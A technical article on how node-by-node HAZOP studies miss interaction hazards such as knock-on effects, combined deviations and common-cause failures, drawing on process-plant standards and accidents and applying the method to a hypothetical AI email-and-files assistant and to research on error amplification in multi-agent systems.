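# Interaction hazards that node-by-node HAZOP misses, in process plants and AI agents

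## Nodes, deviations and the limits HAZOP's own standard admits

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for ways a system could go wrong. The team divides the system into sections, called nodes. For each node, the team asks how its behaviour could deviate from what the designer wants, what could cause the deviation and what harm could follow. Engineers first used the method in process plants that move and treat fluids, and have since extended it to software, railways, medical devices and written procedures.

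Because a HAZOP examines one node at a time, it can miss hazards that arise from how nodes affect one another. This is an old problem in process plants. It is also relevant to AI agents, in which a language model works with email, files, stored notes and other programs, and text from any of these can affect what happens in the others.

IEC 61882, an application guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general reference for HAZOP. It first appeared in 2001, and BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces that edition word for word as a British standard. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment.

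### How a study proceeds

BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. A study leader from outside the design project runs the sessions, and a recorder documents them. A designer explains how the system should respond, a user explains how people will operate it, and specialists join as needed. The best time for a study is just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail to answer the team's questions and changes are still possible.

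The team marks out nodes on the system's drawings, procedures and models, which the standard collectively calls the "design representation". The standard calls a node a "part". According to *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from the process-safety firm Primatech, "part" replaced "node" so that the guide would suit other industries too. A node can be physical, such as a pipe with its pump, or logical, such as one step in an operating procedure. Complex or dangerous systems need small nodes, while larger nodes speed up the study of a simple system.

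For each node, the team states the design intent, the range of behaviour the designer wants from it. The team then breaks the intent into elements, typically a material, an activity performed on it, a source and a destination. It applies a set of guidewords to each element, which are short prompts used to identify possible deviations from the intent.

| Guideword | Meaning | In a process plant | In a programmable system |
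|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing of the intent happens | No flow | No data or control signal |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data at a higher rate than intended |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data at a lower rate than intended |
| AS WELL AS | Something additional | Impurities present | A spurious extra signal |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | Part of a fluid transfer | Incomplete data |
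| REVERSE | Logical opposite | Reverse flow in a pipe | Normally not relevant |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material | Incorrect data |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong clock time | Cooling too soon or too late | Signals too soon or too late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong place in a sequence | Mixing at the wrong step | Signals out of sequence |

When a guideword yields a credible deviation, the team looks for its causes and consequences. It notes existing safeguards, agrees on an action and names a person to carry it out. The team must record the hazard even if a safeguard already exists. It then moves to the next guideword, the next element and finally the next node, until it has covered the whole description.

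BSI presents the questions for a node as a matrix, with guidewords as rows and elements as columns. A single pipe with four elements and eleven guidewords has 44 cells, though many make no sense. The search is comprehensive only if the elements cover every relevant aspect of the design intent and the guidewords cover every kind of deviation. This is hard to achieve even within one node, and the matrix has no cells for pairs of nodes.

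### One row of a worksheet

The introductory example in the standard, adapted from the original publication on HAZOP, is a deliberately simplified plant. Two pumps continuously move materials A and B from their supply tanks into a reactor, where they form product C. A must always be in excess of B in the reactor, or there is a danger of explosion. The example omits pressure, temperature, stirring and many other details that a real study would need.

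The node under examination is the line from A's tank to the reactor, including pump A. Its design intent is to transfer A continuously at a flow rate, F_A, greater than B's flow rate, F_B.

One row of the worksheet applies LESS to the activity "transfer", which gives a reduced flow of A as the deviation. The team lists a partly blocked line, a leak and an underperforming pump as possible causes. The only consequence listed is "explosion", and the drawing shows no safeguards, so the team judges the situation not acceptable. As in an earlier row for no flow of A, the action is to measure the flow of A, sound an alarm when it is low, and fit a trip (an automatic shutdown) that stops pump B.

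A small drop in F_A does no harm as long as F_A stays above F_B, and the danger begins when the two rates become equal. Stopping pump B is an effective remedy whatever has happened to A, because it brings F_B to zero.

Pump B, however, belongs to a different node. The team could find the hazard from the A line alone because that line's design intent included a relation between the two nodes. If the intent had been "transfer A at ten litres a minute", LESS would have produced "under ten litres a minute", and nothing in the node would have indicated an explosion. Someone on the team would have had to remember what B was doing at the other end of the reactor.

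The team refines the trip in other rows of the same worksheet. A leak could let A escape before it reaches the reactor, so the team asks for the flow sensor to be placed as close to the reactor as possible. A fractured line could quickly cut off the reactor's supply of A, so the trip must respond fast enough to prevent the explosion. Each of these rows still starts from one deviation in one line. The team then moves to another node, perhaps the line for B, and goes through the guidewords again. Neither pass has a row for simultaneous drifts in the two flows that are each too small to matter alone.

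### What clause 5.3 concedes

Clause 5.3 of the standard's 2001 edition describes the method's limitations. HAZOP considers the parts of a system individually and examines the effects of deviations on each, but a serious hazard sometimes involves an interaction between several parts. The clause recommends studying such a hazard in more detail with event trees or fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

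That advice helps with a hazard somebody has already noticed, because a fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and an event tree starts from an event. If the node-by-node examination missed the interaction, the team may have no reason to draw either tree. Analysts have since developed methods that start with the whole system, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

Clause 5.3 also states that in a highly interlinked system a deviation in one place may have its cause somewhere else, so a sound local fix can leave the real cause untouched. The committee writes that many accidents have followed small local modifications with unforeseen knock-on effects elsewhere. A team can prevent this by tracing the implications of each deviation from one part to the next, but BSI says that "in practice this is frequently not done". The clause cites no survey or count to support "many" or "frequently".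 The expert committee's judgement still carries some weight, because it was writing a guide to the method and had no obvious motive to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Another limitation is that a HAZOP considers only the parts that appear on the design description, so the team does not examine activities or operations that the people who prepared it left out. Elsewhere in the guide, BSI requires an accurate and complete description before the study begins and asks that it cover the system's interactions with other systems, with its operators and possibly with the environment.

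These limitations need different remedies. Applying HAZOP more carefully would fix the failure to carry implications forward, since the method already allows for this. It would not reveal a pipe that is missing from the drawing or add a matrix cell that covers two nodes at once. The committee concluded that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard, and that the study of a complex system should not depend entirely on HAZOP.

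The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), keeps clause 5.3 on limitations. Primatech records that it replaces the remark about what teams frequently fail to do with a requirement to follow causes and consequences across the system. It also warns that in a highly interlinked system this may not cover every eventuality, and that a more rigorous event analysis might be necessary. Primatech takes the change as a sign of rising expectations for safety studies. The change is not evidence that practice improved between the two editions, because the new wording is a requirement and does not describe what teams did.

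The 2016 edition also softens the passage on the design description, stating that activities missing from the description "might not always be considered". As a partial remedy, teams can apply extra, non-specific guidewords for matters such as access and maintenance, and can finish with a "common sense check" against a checklist. The edition also tells teams to re-examine a completed part, if necessary, when another part changes, and invites them to consider the system as a whole at the end of each part. Primatech's list of notable differences does not mention the statement that HAZOP considers parts individually, but this does not establish whether the 2001 wording survived.

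One workaround practitioners use is the "global node", which Primatech describes as a node that stands for the whole process or some aspect of it. It gives the team a place to discuss events that would affect many nodes at once, such as a flood or a loss of electric power. Primatech recommends it partly because a team that concentrates on individual nodes may omit scenarios. However, a global node does not supply a list of interactions to look for, so the team still has to think of them.

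### Hazards that cross nodes

A cross-node interaction hazard depends on how two or more nodes affect one another, and nobody can recognise it from one node alone. Reduced flow of A does its damage in the reactor, outside the A line, but it fails the second condition because the line's design intent mentions B, which lets the team recognise the hazard from that line alone. If the intent left out B, the same physical hazard would meet the definition. Whether a hazard counts as cross-node depends partly on where the team draws its node boundaries and how it words its design intents.

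There are five kinds:

- A knock-on effect is a deviation in one node that does its harm in another.
- A combined deviation is a set of two or more deviations, each tolerable alone, that are dangerous when present together.
- An unsafe interaction without deviation occurs when every node keeps to its design intent and the combination still does harm.
- A feedback loop arises when the output of a node returns to it through other nodes, so that a small error can sustain itself or grow.
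- A missing connection is a path between nodes that exists in the real system but not in the design description.

The number of pairs of nodes that might interact grows faster than the number of nodes. A system of n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 nodes make 190 pairs and 40 make 780. Most pairs in a plant have no direct connection, and a team can dismiss those quickly. But the usual advice to use smaller nodes where the danger is greater creates more boundaries in the systems where a missed interaction would do the most harm.

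### A company assistant as a set of nodes

An AI agent can also have nodes, because none of the definitions requires pipes. BSI counts data and software as "material" in the general sense and expects nodes in a computer-based system to usually concern information.

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a file search, that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a request for it. The context window is the text the model can read when it chooses its next step, including earlier tool results. Memory is text that the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task.

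A hypothetical company assistant serves one employee. It reads her mail, searches the company's files, sends mail on her behalf, keeps a memory of her work and can start a sub-agent to do research on the web. When she asks it to confirm a delivery date with a supplier, her request enters the context window, and the model produces a call to the file search. The software runs the search and adds the order document to the context window. The model may then call the mail reader for the supplier's last message, draft a reply and call the mail sender. At every step, the model's choice depends on everything in the window at that point.

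A HAZOP team could divide this assistant into eight candidate nodes. The deviations in the table are examples, one for each node.

| Node | Design intent | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | States tasks, answers questions, corrects mistakes | NO: she does not answer a request for approval |
| Language model | Chooses the next step that serves her request | BEFORE: it calls the mail sender before the file search |
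| Context window | Holds all the text the current task needs | PART OF: early instructions drop out when the window is full |
| Mail reader | Returns the messages relevant to the task | MORE: it returns the whole mailbox |
| File search | Returns matching files that she has the right to open | LESS: it returns two of the five relevant files |
| Mail sender | Delivers the intended message to the intended recipient | OTHER THAN: the message goes to a different person of the same name |
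| Memory | Stores facts about her work and returns them in later sessions | AS WELL AS: it stores a passing remark as a standing rule |
| Web-research sub-agent | Answers one question from public sources | LATE: its answer arrives after the reply has gone out |

The guidewords transfer fairly easily, and each row could continue to causes, consequences and safeguards as in the reactor example. The design intents are less precise, though. "Serves her request" contains no inequality to check, but BSI asks teams to divide the system so that they can adequately define the intent of each part.

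The choice of nodes is debatable. Writing to memory and reading from it could be separate nodes, since days may pass between the two. The sub-agent has its own language model and context window, and a team that treats it as one node will not examine how they affect each other. Splitting it would let the team examine those effects as relations between nodes, but would add more pairs to consider, and the eight nodes in the table already make 28 pairs.

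## Knock-on effects from one node to another

A knock-on effect needs only one deviation, such as the reduced flow of A in the reactor example, whereas a combined deviation needs at least two. The guidewords already produce that one deviation, so an ordinary HAZOP has a good chance of catching the knock-on effect. The hard part is following the consequences far enough.

### Local causes and distant consequences

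The working rule is to look for causes inside the node under study and follow the consequences wherever they lead. In *HAZOP-How far do you go?*, a thread on the engineering forum Eng-Tips, a contributor called JOM asked experienced practitioners how this works when a deviation D1 has a consequence C1, which causes a second deviation D2 with its own consequence C2, and so on. Another contributor, owg, replied that the team studies only the equipment in the current node, "but the consequences are global".

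Restricting the search for causes to the node being studied keeps the work manageable. Otherwise, the team would find the same blocked line again in every node downstream. Under the rule, the team considers the blocked line once, in the node that contains it, but may then have only one chance to trace its consequences.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives similar advice in its 2001 guide to HAZOP, which owg quotes in the thread. When a consequence falls outside the node, the team leader can include it in the discussion straight away, or note it and return to it at a more suitable point. The team must cover such consequences fully, "however distant they may be".

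### Why teams stop too early

Deferring a consequence is risky because studies take a long time. *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse* (Pasman and Rogers, 2016) estimates that a study takes a team of at least five people one to eight weeks, depending on the size of the plant. *Towards phenomena-based HAZOP support* (Contessotto, 2024) reproduces figures for five studies that each took 40 to 65 hours of meetings. Days can pass between the session that defers a consequence and the session on the node where it does harm. By then, the person who raised it may be absent, and the note may be one line among hundreds.

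The order in which teams analyse the nodes causes problems too. Contessotto notes that teams sometimes depart from the best order because of who is available. They may also discover halfway through a node that they need results from one they have not yet analysed, so they have to switch to that node and come back later.

Knock-on effects are even harder to trace when separate teams study adjoining units. If a consequence extends beyond the first unit, the first team has to pass it on as a note in a report, and the second team may already have finished its study. The effect can then go untraced across the boundary even if each team studies its own unit carefully.

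A team may also limit how far it follows a chain. JOM suggested "no further than two downstream steps" as an example of such a limit, and asked whether a team could assume that its first recommendation would break the chain. These were questions, so they do not show how often teams stop there. But a team that stops at a fixed limit may choose too weak a safeguard, because a suitable choice depends on how the chain ends. For example, an alarm may seem sufficient if the team follows an overfilled tank only as far as a spill inside the surrounding containment wall, but the team would want a stronger safeguard if the spill could reach a furnace and ignite.

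JOM also describes an Australian criminal trial that depended on this issue. An employer had not carried out a HAZOP, and a heat exchanger failed after a loss of hot oil made it cold enough to become brittle. The prosecution had to convince the jury that a HAZOP would have connected the loss of oil with the brittle metal. An expert witness for the defence replied that a HAZOP's outcome depends greatly on the team, and that this was a very long chain involving multiple failures. The jury convicted the employer. The verdict is some evidence of what a jury expects from a competent team, but it is weak evidence of what HAZOP teams find in practice, since no team had studied the plant.

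*Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems* (Németh and Cameron, 2018) lists "confusion as to the propagation paths" among HAZOP's recurring problems. The list draws on earlier reviews and does not estimate how many hazards teams miss for this reason.

### The Milford Haven explosion

Small modifications made after the original study create the same problem, because engineers may review the equipment they are changing without checking which other parts of the plant depend on it. The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is a well-known example.

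On 24 July, an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units. In the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, the control valve at a vessel's outlet was shut while liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burned off unwanted gas.

A flare drum between the relief system and the flare was meant to collect liquid so that only gas reached the flare, and pumps then emptied the drum. After the refinery modified the pump-out arrangement, the drum could no longer discharge a large inflow quickly unless someone intervened. The drum overfilled, liquid entered the outlet line, and the line broke. The escaping hydrocarbons ignited and exploded.

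The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, records that the control system showed the valve as open when it was shut, and that the refinery modified the plant without assessing the potential consequences. The summary lists HAZOP among the relevant measures for managing such changes.

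The drum protected the flare line from liquid arriving from other units, so the pump-out affected more than the disposal of liquid in one drum. A reviewer who treated it as a local matter and considered only the normal amount of liquid in the drum could have found the new arrangement adequate. To see the danger, the reviewer had to ask how much liquid the rest of the refinery could send to the drum in an emergency.

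The operators also had trouble seeing the wider process. According to HSE, their control screens did not give the necessary overview, and too many alarms made their response less effective. They also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview might have helped them notice that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it.

The refinery had not assessed the modification at all, so the accident does not show that HAZOP overlooked a knock-on effect. Nor is it a pure example of a knock-on effect, because the explosion depended on both the shut valve, which sent liquid towards the drum, and the weaker pump-out, which let the drum overfill. It does show how far a deviation can travel, in this case from a valve in one unit to a broken pipe in the flare system.

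### Tracing deviations with a signed directed graph

Software can do some of the tracing. *State-Based Modelling in Hazard Identification*, by McCoy, Zhou and Chung, says that the signed directed graph is the most commonly used model for automated hazard identification in chemical plants. Each point in the graph is a process variable, such as a flow, a level or a temperature. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and its sign shows whether they move in the same direction (plus) or in opposite directions (minus).

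To trace a deviation, write +1 for a variable that is too high and −1 for one that is too low. At each arrow, multiply by the arrow's sign. A simplified version of the path at Milford Haven has four variables:

| Variable | Arrow from the variable above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow out of the vessel | Starting point | −1 | Too low |
| Liquid level in the vessel | Minus | −1 × −1 = +1 | Too high |
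| Liquid flow into the relief system | Plus | +1 × +1 = +1 | Too high |
| Liquid level in the flare drum | Plus | +1 × +1 = +1 | Too high |

LESS flow at the vessel's outlet therefore causes MORE level in the flare drum. The calculation does not depend on where the team drew its node boundaries or how many days separate the sessions. It also works backwards, so an engineer who plans to change the drum's pump-out can start from a high level in the drum and follow the arrows back to everything that could cause it, including the shut valve in another unit.

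A computer can trace these knock-on effects for every variable in a large plant. McCoy and Chung describe HAZID, a program that models the plant as a signed directed graph and searches every path by which a fault could spread. Németh and Cameron use a related method on a bulk liquid storage facility that spans two linked plant drawings. When they enter a rupture of the inlet control valve on a tank, the results include a large leak to the environment, a loss of flow into the tank, and reverse flow out of the tank into the section before it. A team that follows consequences only downstream could miss the reverse flow.

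Such a search also produces many paths that cannot occur in the real plant, partly because the arrows have signs but no sizes. If the flow out of the vessel falls by one per cent, the level may rise slightly and settle well below the relief line. But the graph gives the same result as for a completely shut valve, because both cases count as flow "too low".

Two paths can also predict opposite effects. Suppose too much cold liquid enters a closed vessel containing liquid and vapour. The level rises and compresses the vapour, which raises the pressure, so the signs along this path are plus times plus, which gives plus. The cold liquid also lowers the temperature, which lowers the pressure, so the signs along this path are minus times plus, which gives minus. The graph therefore predicts both high and low pressure, and you need the actual quantities to tell which effect is larger.

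In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues describe running into these limits with AutoHAZID, a Loughborough University program that traces faults in this way. They compared its output with conventional HAZOP reports and identified four rules of thumb that human teams used and the program lacked. They then worked on filtering the program's scenarios. Filtering is necessary because engineers who receive too many impossible scenarios may overlook a real one. But a filter that is too strict could also remove the unusual path that the search was meant to find.

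The evidence that these programs find more real hazards is limited. Pasman and Rogers found no systematic comparison between several computer-assisted methods and human teams, and described some of the individual results as quite disappointing. Contessotto later compared an automated analysis with the HAZOP standard's worksheet for the reactor with materials A and B. He concluded that automation made the analysis more comprehensive and efficient, but experts still had to supply depth and context and check the results.

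The comparison covered one small plant, which Contessotto simplified further by removing A's supply tank, the air vent and the overflow protection. A graph cannot show a deviation that starts in a tank it omits, or a connection its builders do not know about. Within those limits, a graph is a good remedy for a team that loses track of a chain, provided someone has time to check the paths it produces.

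### A wrong figure in a sent mail

A knock-on effect in an AI agent can pass through ordinary text. Suppose the employee asks the company assistant to look up the import duty on a shipment worth €40,000 and send a customer the total price. The model starts the web-research sub-agent to find the current rate. The sub-agent opens an outdated page and reports a duty of 2%, when the correct rate is 12%.

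The main model's context window now contains the 2% figure, but not the page it came from. The model adds €800 to the price and drafts an email quoting €40,800. The correct total is €44,800. The mail sender works as intended and delivers the message to the right customer. The company must correct its offer or lose €4,000.

In a HAZOP, the team would find this deviation by applying the guideword OTHER THAN to the sub-agent's node. If it stopped at that node's boundary, it would record "incorrect answer in the context window", which sounds minor. The harm occurs in the mail, which the team reaches by following the consequence through the model's calculation. Examining the mail sender by itself would not help, because that node worked correctly.

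Nobody downstream can easily notice the mistake. The model has a plausible percentage and no conflicting information. The employee may approve the draft, but she asked for the lookup because she did not know the rate. Two possible remedies are to have the sub-agent return the relevant passage and its date with the figure, and to check the rate against an official source before the mail goes out. If the assistant also stored the 2% in memory, the mistake could affect later sessions, which would make it part of a feedback loop.

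A signed directed graph can represent this example, because a duty that is too low leads to a price that is too low. Many other errors are not a matter of too high or too low, such as when the sub-agent names the wrong manufacturer for a part. A graph without signs could still show that the wrong answer may reach the mail sender, the memory and every other tool the model can call. It would not show which of these routes matters for a particular task, so it would produce many false paths.

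### Error amplification between agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied how the arrangement of several agents affects their performance and errors. It tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a similar computing budget.

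In the independent arrangement, several agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator agent assigns the work and checks the results before combining them. The company assistant is closer to the centralised arrangement, since one model receives the sub-agent's answer and decides how to use it. The researchers also tested a decentralised arrangement, in which agents debate each other, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

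Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the share of tasks that a group of agents fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. The trace-level factor is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, based on the text they produce while working.

The last column of this table is the task-level factor calculated from the average success rates.

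| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Average success rate | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The independent agents failed about 18% more often than the single agents, a real disadvantage but far smaller than the figure of 17.2 might suggest. That figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, and a group that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above most of the ratios in the table.

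*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on the ratio of a group's failure rate to a single agent's. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p* independently of the others, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The probability of failure is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is never more than *np*, so the group fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent. With four agents and a 10% chance of error, the group fails 34% of the time, or 3.4 times as often as one agent.

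Checking can reverse this. If an orchestrator detects and corrects three quarters of the errors, each agent's chance of contributing an uncorrected error drops from 10% to 2.5%. The group of four then fails 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than one unchecked agent. This assumes that the agents err independently, which isn't true when two of them consult the same outdated page.

The trace-level factor is also a poor guide to which arrangement works best. The decentralised agents had the second-highest factor and the highest success rate. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model of performance and found no significant main effect for error amplification after accounting for other features such as efficiency. That test is not very sensitive, however, because they used one trace-level value per arrangement for all six sets of tasks.

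The researchers also counted types of error, which gives more direct evidence. One type, "numerical drift", means a result is more than 5% off the correct value because mistakes in rounding or unit conversion have accumulated. The rate was 23.2% for independent agents, 18.3% for centralised ones and 26.4% in the hybrid arrangement, where the researchers say rounding errors spread between agents. An orchestrator therefore seems to reduce numerical errors, but most of them remained.

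Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% across the arrangements with some form of checking. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to structured numerical outputs that are easier to verify. This is encouraging for figures such as an import duty. However, fewer errors did not make centralised agents more successful overall. They did much better than single agents in financial analysis but much worse in a planning game, where dividing up the work hindered them. They also needed almost four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent.

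A more capable agent will not necessarily challenge an earlier agent's mistake. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a 2026 position paper, argues that larger models can make the problem worse. It reports that large models reached almost total agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models kept more of their independence. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive justifications, which make other agents more likely to defer to them.

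The two sets of results are compatible if agents correct errors only when they have both the task of checking and something to check against. The orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' study had several agents' work to compare. The company assistant has one answer from one sub-agent, so asking the model to "double-check" the 2% may only repeat the calculation with the same wrong rate.

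## Combined deviations and shared causes

A team can miss a combined deviation even if it examines every node carefully, because each deviation looks harmless alone. Suppose that in the HAZOP standard's reactor, where A must flow in faster than B, A normally flows at 120 litres a minute and B at 100.

| Situation | Flow of A | Flow of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 120 | 100 | Safe |
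| A falls by 15% | 102 | 100 | Safe |
| B rises by 15% | 120 | 115 | Safe |
| Both happen together | 102 | 115 | Danger of explosion |

A alone would have to fall by almost 17%, or B alone would have to rise by 20%, to make the two flows equal. If A falls and B rises by the same percentage, a little over 9% is enough.

If engineers set the worksheet's trip to stop pump B when A's flow drops to 101 litres a minute, the trip works as long as B's flow stays at 100. But if B's flow has risen to 115, the danger begins when A's drops to 115, and the trip does nothing until A's reaches 101. A trip that compares the two flows would cover every combination because it measures the dangerous condition itself, but a team that considers the flows one at a time has little reason to ask for one.

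### The double jeopardy rule

Many teams set combinations aside under a rule known as "double jeopardy". In hazard analysis, the term means two independent initiating events (the failures or mistakes that start an accident) happening at the same time.

Urząd Dozoru Technicznego (2025), Poland's technical inspection authority, traces the idea to a 1997 guide from the American Petroleum Institute (API) on protecting equipment against excessive pressure. The guide told designers not to assume that two causes of overpressure would occur at once if they had no process, mechanical or electrical link. Nigel Hyatt applied the term to hazard analysis in a 2003 handbook, and added that events with a common cause do not qualify. API's 2014 standard also excludes hidden faults, which go unnoticed until a test or an emergency, treating them as conditions that may already exist when another failure occurs.

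Some teams apply the rule much more broadly. H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website, describes a new safety coordinator who found that her plant's analysis team had for years discarded any scenario with more than one failure, and that no auditor or inspector had objected. Almost every serious accident involves an initiating event followed by the failure of at least one safeguard, so this practice removes most of the scenarios the team should study. The case is an anonymous teaching example and does not show how common the mistake is.

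Supporters of the rule argue that two independent failures rarely happen together, and that safeguards against each one will usually protect against both. Process Improvement Institute, a firm that leads HAZOPs and trains team leaders, gives the example of a reactor that receives too much catalyst just as its agitator fails. If the reactor has enough safeguards against each problem, the firm considers it very likely that they will also cover the combination. The rule also saves time, because a plant has far more possible pairs of failures than a team could discuss.

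### How often two failures coincide

Suppose two independent failures each happen 0.1 times a year, and each lasts a day before someone repairs it. They coincide if either starts while the other is still present, so the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 2/365, or about 0.000055 a year. At about once in 18,000 years, a team could reasonably prioritize other hazards.

Now suppose the first failure is a hidden fault that engineers find only at a yearly test. Each occurrence lasts six months on average, so the fault is present about 5% of the time. The second failure still happens 0.1 times a year, so the two coincide 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year.

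A common cause can have the same effect. If each item fails 0.1 times a year and 5% of those failures come from an event that disables both at once, such as a power cut, they fail together 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year, however quickly repairs follow.

| Situation | Rate per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, each repaired in a day | 0.000055 | 18,000 years |
| One failure hidden until a yearly test | 0.005 | 200 years |
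| A common cause behind 5% of failures | 0.005 | 200 years |

A hidden fault or a common cause therefore makes the combination about 90 times as frequent. Even if both failures were visible, the rate would still be about 0.0016 a year, or 30 times the original figure, if each took a month to repair.

Urząd Dozoru Technicznego applies this reasoning to a pressure vessel with two gas supplies. Each supply has a device that reduces its pressure, and the engineers must decide whether the vessel's relief valve should handle the flow from one failed device or both. The devices are independent, and a pressure alarm reveals either failure. Allowing four hours to make the system safe after one device fails, the inspectorate calculates that the two failures would coincide 9 times in a million years, which is rare enough to size the valve for a single failure.

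If both faults stay hidden until a yearly test, multiplying the two yearly rates gives roughly the right combined rate, 0.01 a year. The valve must then handle both flows. It must also handle both if the designers connect the two supplies to one pressure controller. With this small change to the control system, a single fault can open both supply valves, which would otherwise open together only by a very rare coincidence.

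### Common causes and shared services

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *common cause failure* defines the term as two or more failures that result from one event or circumstance. The link between the failures can be procedural as well as physical. For example, if a single step in a procedure covers opening several valves, an operator who skips it leaves them all closed through one mistake rather than several independent ones.

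A common cause can also disable a safeguard along with the equipment it backs up. Process Improvement Institute describes two pumps that feed the same high-pressure refinery unit. If one fails, the refinery loses production, but if both fail, hot liquid could flow backwards from the unit, at 1,500 pounds per square inch, to a feed tank at 150. Some teams list the second pump as a safeguard against failure of the first, but a power cut stops both. Separate power supplies, unlike a better pump, would remove this common cause.

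Maintenance can introduce a common cause of failure into equipment that designers kept separate. The same firm recalls that a mechanic could once work on several engines of one aircraft on the same day and make the same mistake on each. After several flights on which more than one engine failed, American regulators required airlines to stagger the work.

Units in a plant also share services such as electricity, cooling water, electronic communications and the compressed air that operates valves. *Beyond HAZOP* (2018), a conference abstract, argues that analysts often divide a plant into separate studies for management or convenience, and that failures affecting the whole plant then "get lost in the clutter". It lists "global loss of service" and "concurrent safe states" among the scenarios that HAZOP commonly misses. An example of the second is several units responding to a power cut by sending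 gas to the same flare. The abstract gives no count to support "commonly", but the mechanism is plausible because analysts studying each unit separately may judge the loss of service tolerable for that unit.

The global node from the first section works well for a complete loss of power. A partial loss is harder to analyze because the team needs to know which pumps, valves and instruments depend on the failed supply.

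### Baybutt's objections and the replies

Baybutt (2013) warns in *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis* that teams may miss important scenarios and underestimate risks if they do not address multiple failures. Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA*, which refers readers to his article, accepts that safeguards against single failures help against combinations of failures but gives several reasons why they may not be enough.

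Its main example is a pair of distillation columns that send vapour to a shared overhead system. Each column has a level controller, and the overhead system can cope if one controller fails but perhaps not if both do. If an engineer has entered the same wrong setting in both, more reliable controllers will not help. Because either failure alone has modest consequences, the team may not have asked for a safeguard that could handle the load from both failing at once.

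Primatech also points out that an earlier hidden failure, such as a disabled alarm, can make a later one more dangerous. It concludes that teams should consider credible multiple failures, both independent and dependent, because failures with a common cause can be as likely as a single failure.

Practitioners who defend a limited version of the rule accept much of this. Process Improvement Institute tells its clients that HAZOP cannot find every case of double jeopardy, so its teams discuss any cases that seem credible without searching for them systematically. An operator who raises a strange combination has often seen it happen. The firm says its studies still take half the usual time or less, although it has a commercial interest in that claim.

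It also gives an example where ignoring a combination was fatal. In 2008, during a startup at the Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia, an overly concentrated mixture entered a vessel that operators had not filled with solvent. Each mistake had its own immediate cause. The automatic temperature protection was bypassed, and the relief valve was too small for the reaction that followed. According to the firm, nobody had done a HAZOP of the startup procedure, and the analysis of continuous operation had not considered it credible that both mistakes would happen together.

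The mistakes may have been less independent than they appeared. Process Improvement Institute suggests that tired workers are 20 times as likely to make an error, so two errors together become 400 times as likely (20 × 20). It cites no source for the factor of 20, but the reasoning holds for any factor above one. The assumption of independence is weakest during startups, shutdowns and repairs on running equipment, which often put everyone on site under the same pressure.

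Discussing only the combinations of deviations that seem credible is a practical compromise, but it relies on what the team remembers, so it works better for combinations that resemble past accidents than for new ones.

### Fault trees and the AND gate

A fault tree represents a combination with an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur. An OR gate needs only one input. In the reactor example, the unwanted outcome is that A flows no faster than B, and three branches lead to it through an OR gate:

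- A falls by about 17% or more.
- B rises by 20% or more.
- An AND gate joins a smaller fall in A to a smaller rise in B, where the two together make the flows equal.

An analyst can calculate the rate for the AND gate as above if its inputs are independent. A common cause needs a separate branch, because it produces both inputs at once and so bypasses the AND gate. With the earlier figures, the total is 0.000055 + 0.005, and the common cause accounts for about 99% of it. An analyst who draws only the AND gate will underestimate the total by a factor of about 90.

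The tree contains only the branches that somebody thought to draw. The branches are easy to identify for the reactor, because the description of the unwanted outcome includes both flows, so the analyst asks how each could change. In a large plant, the outcome may be "explosion in the exhaust system", which does not direct the analyst to a heat exchanger several vessels away.

### The Torrance refinery explosion

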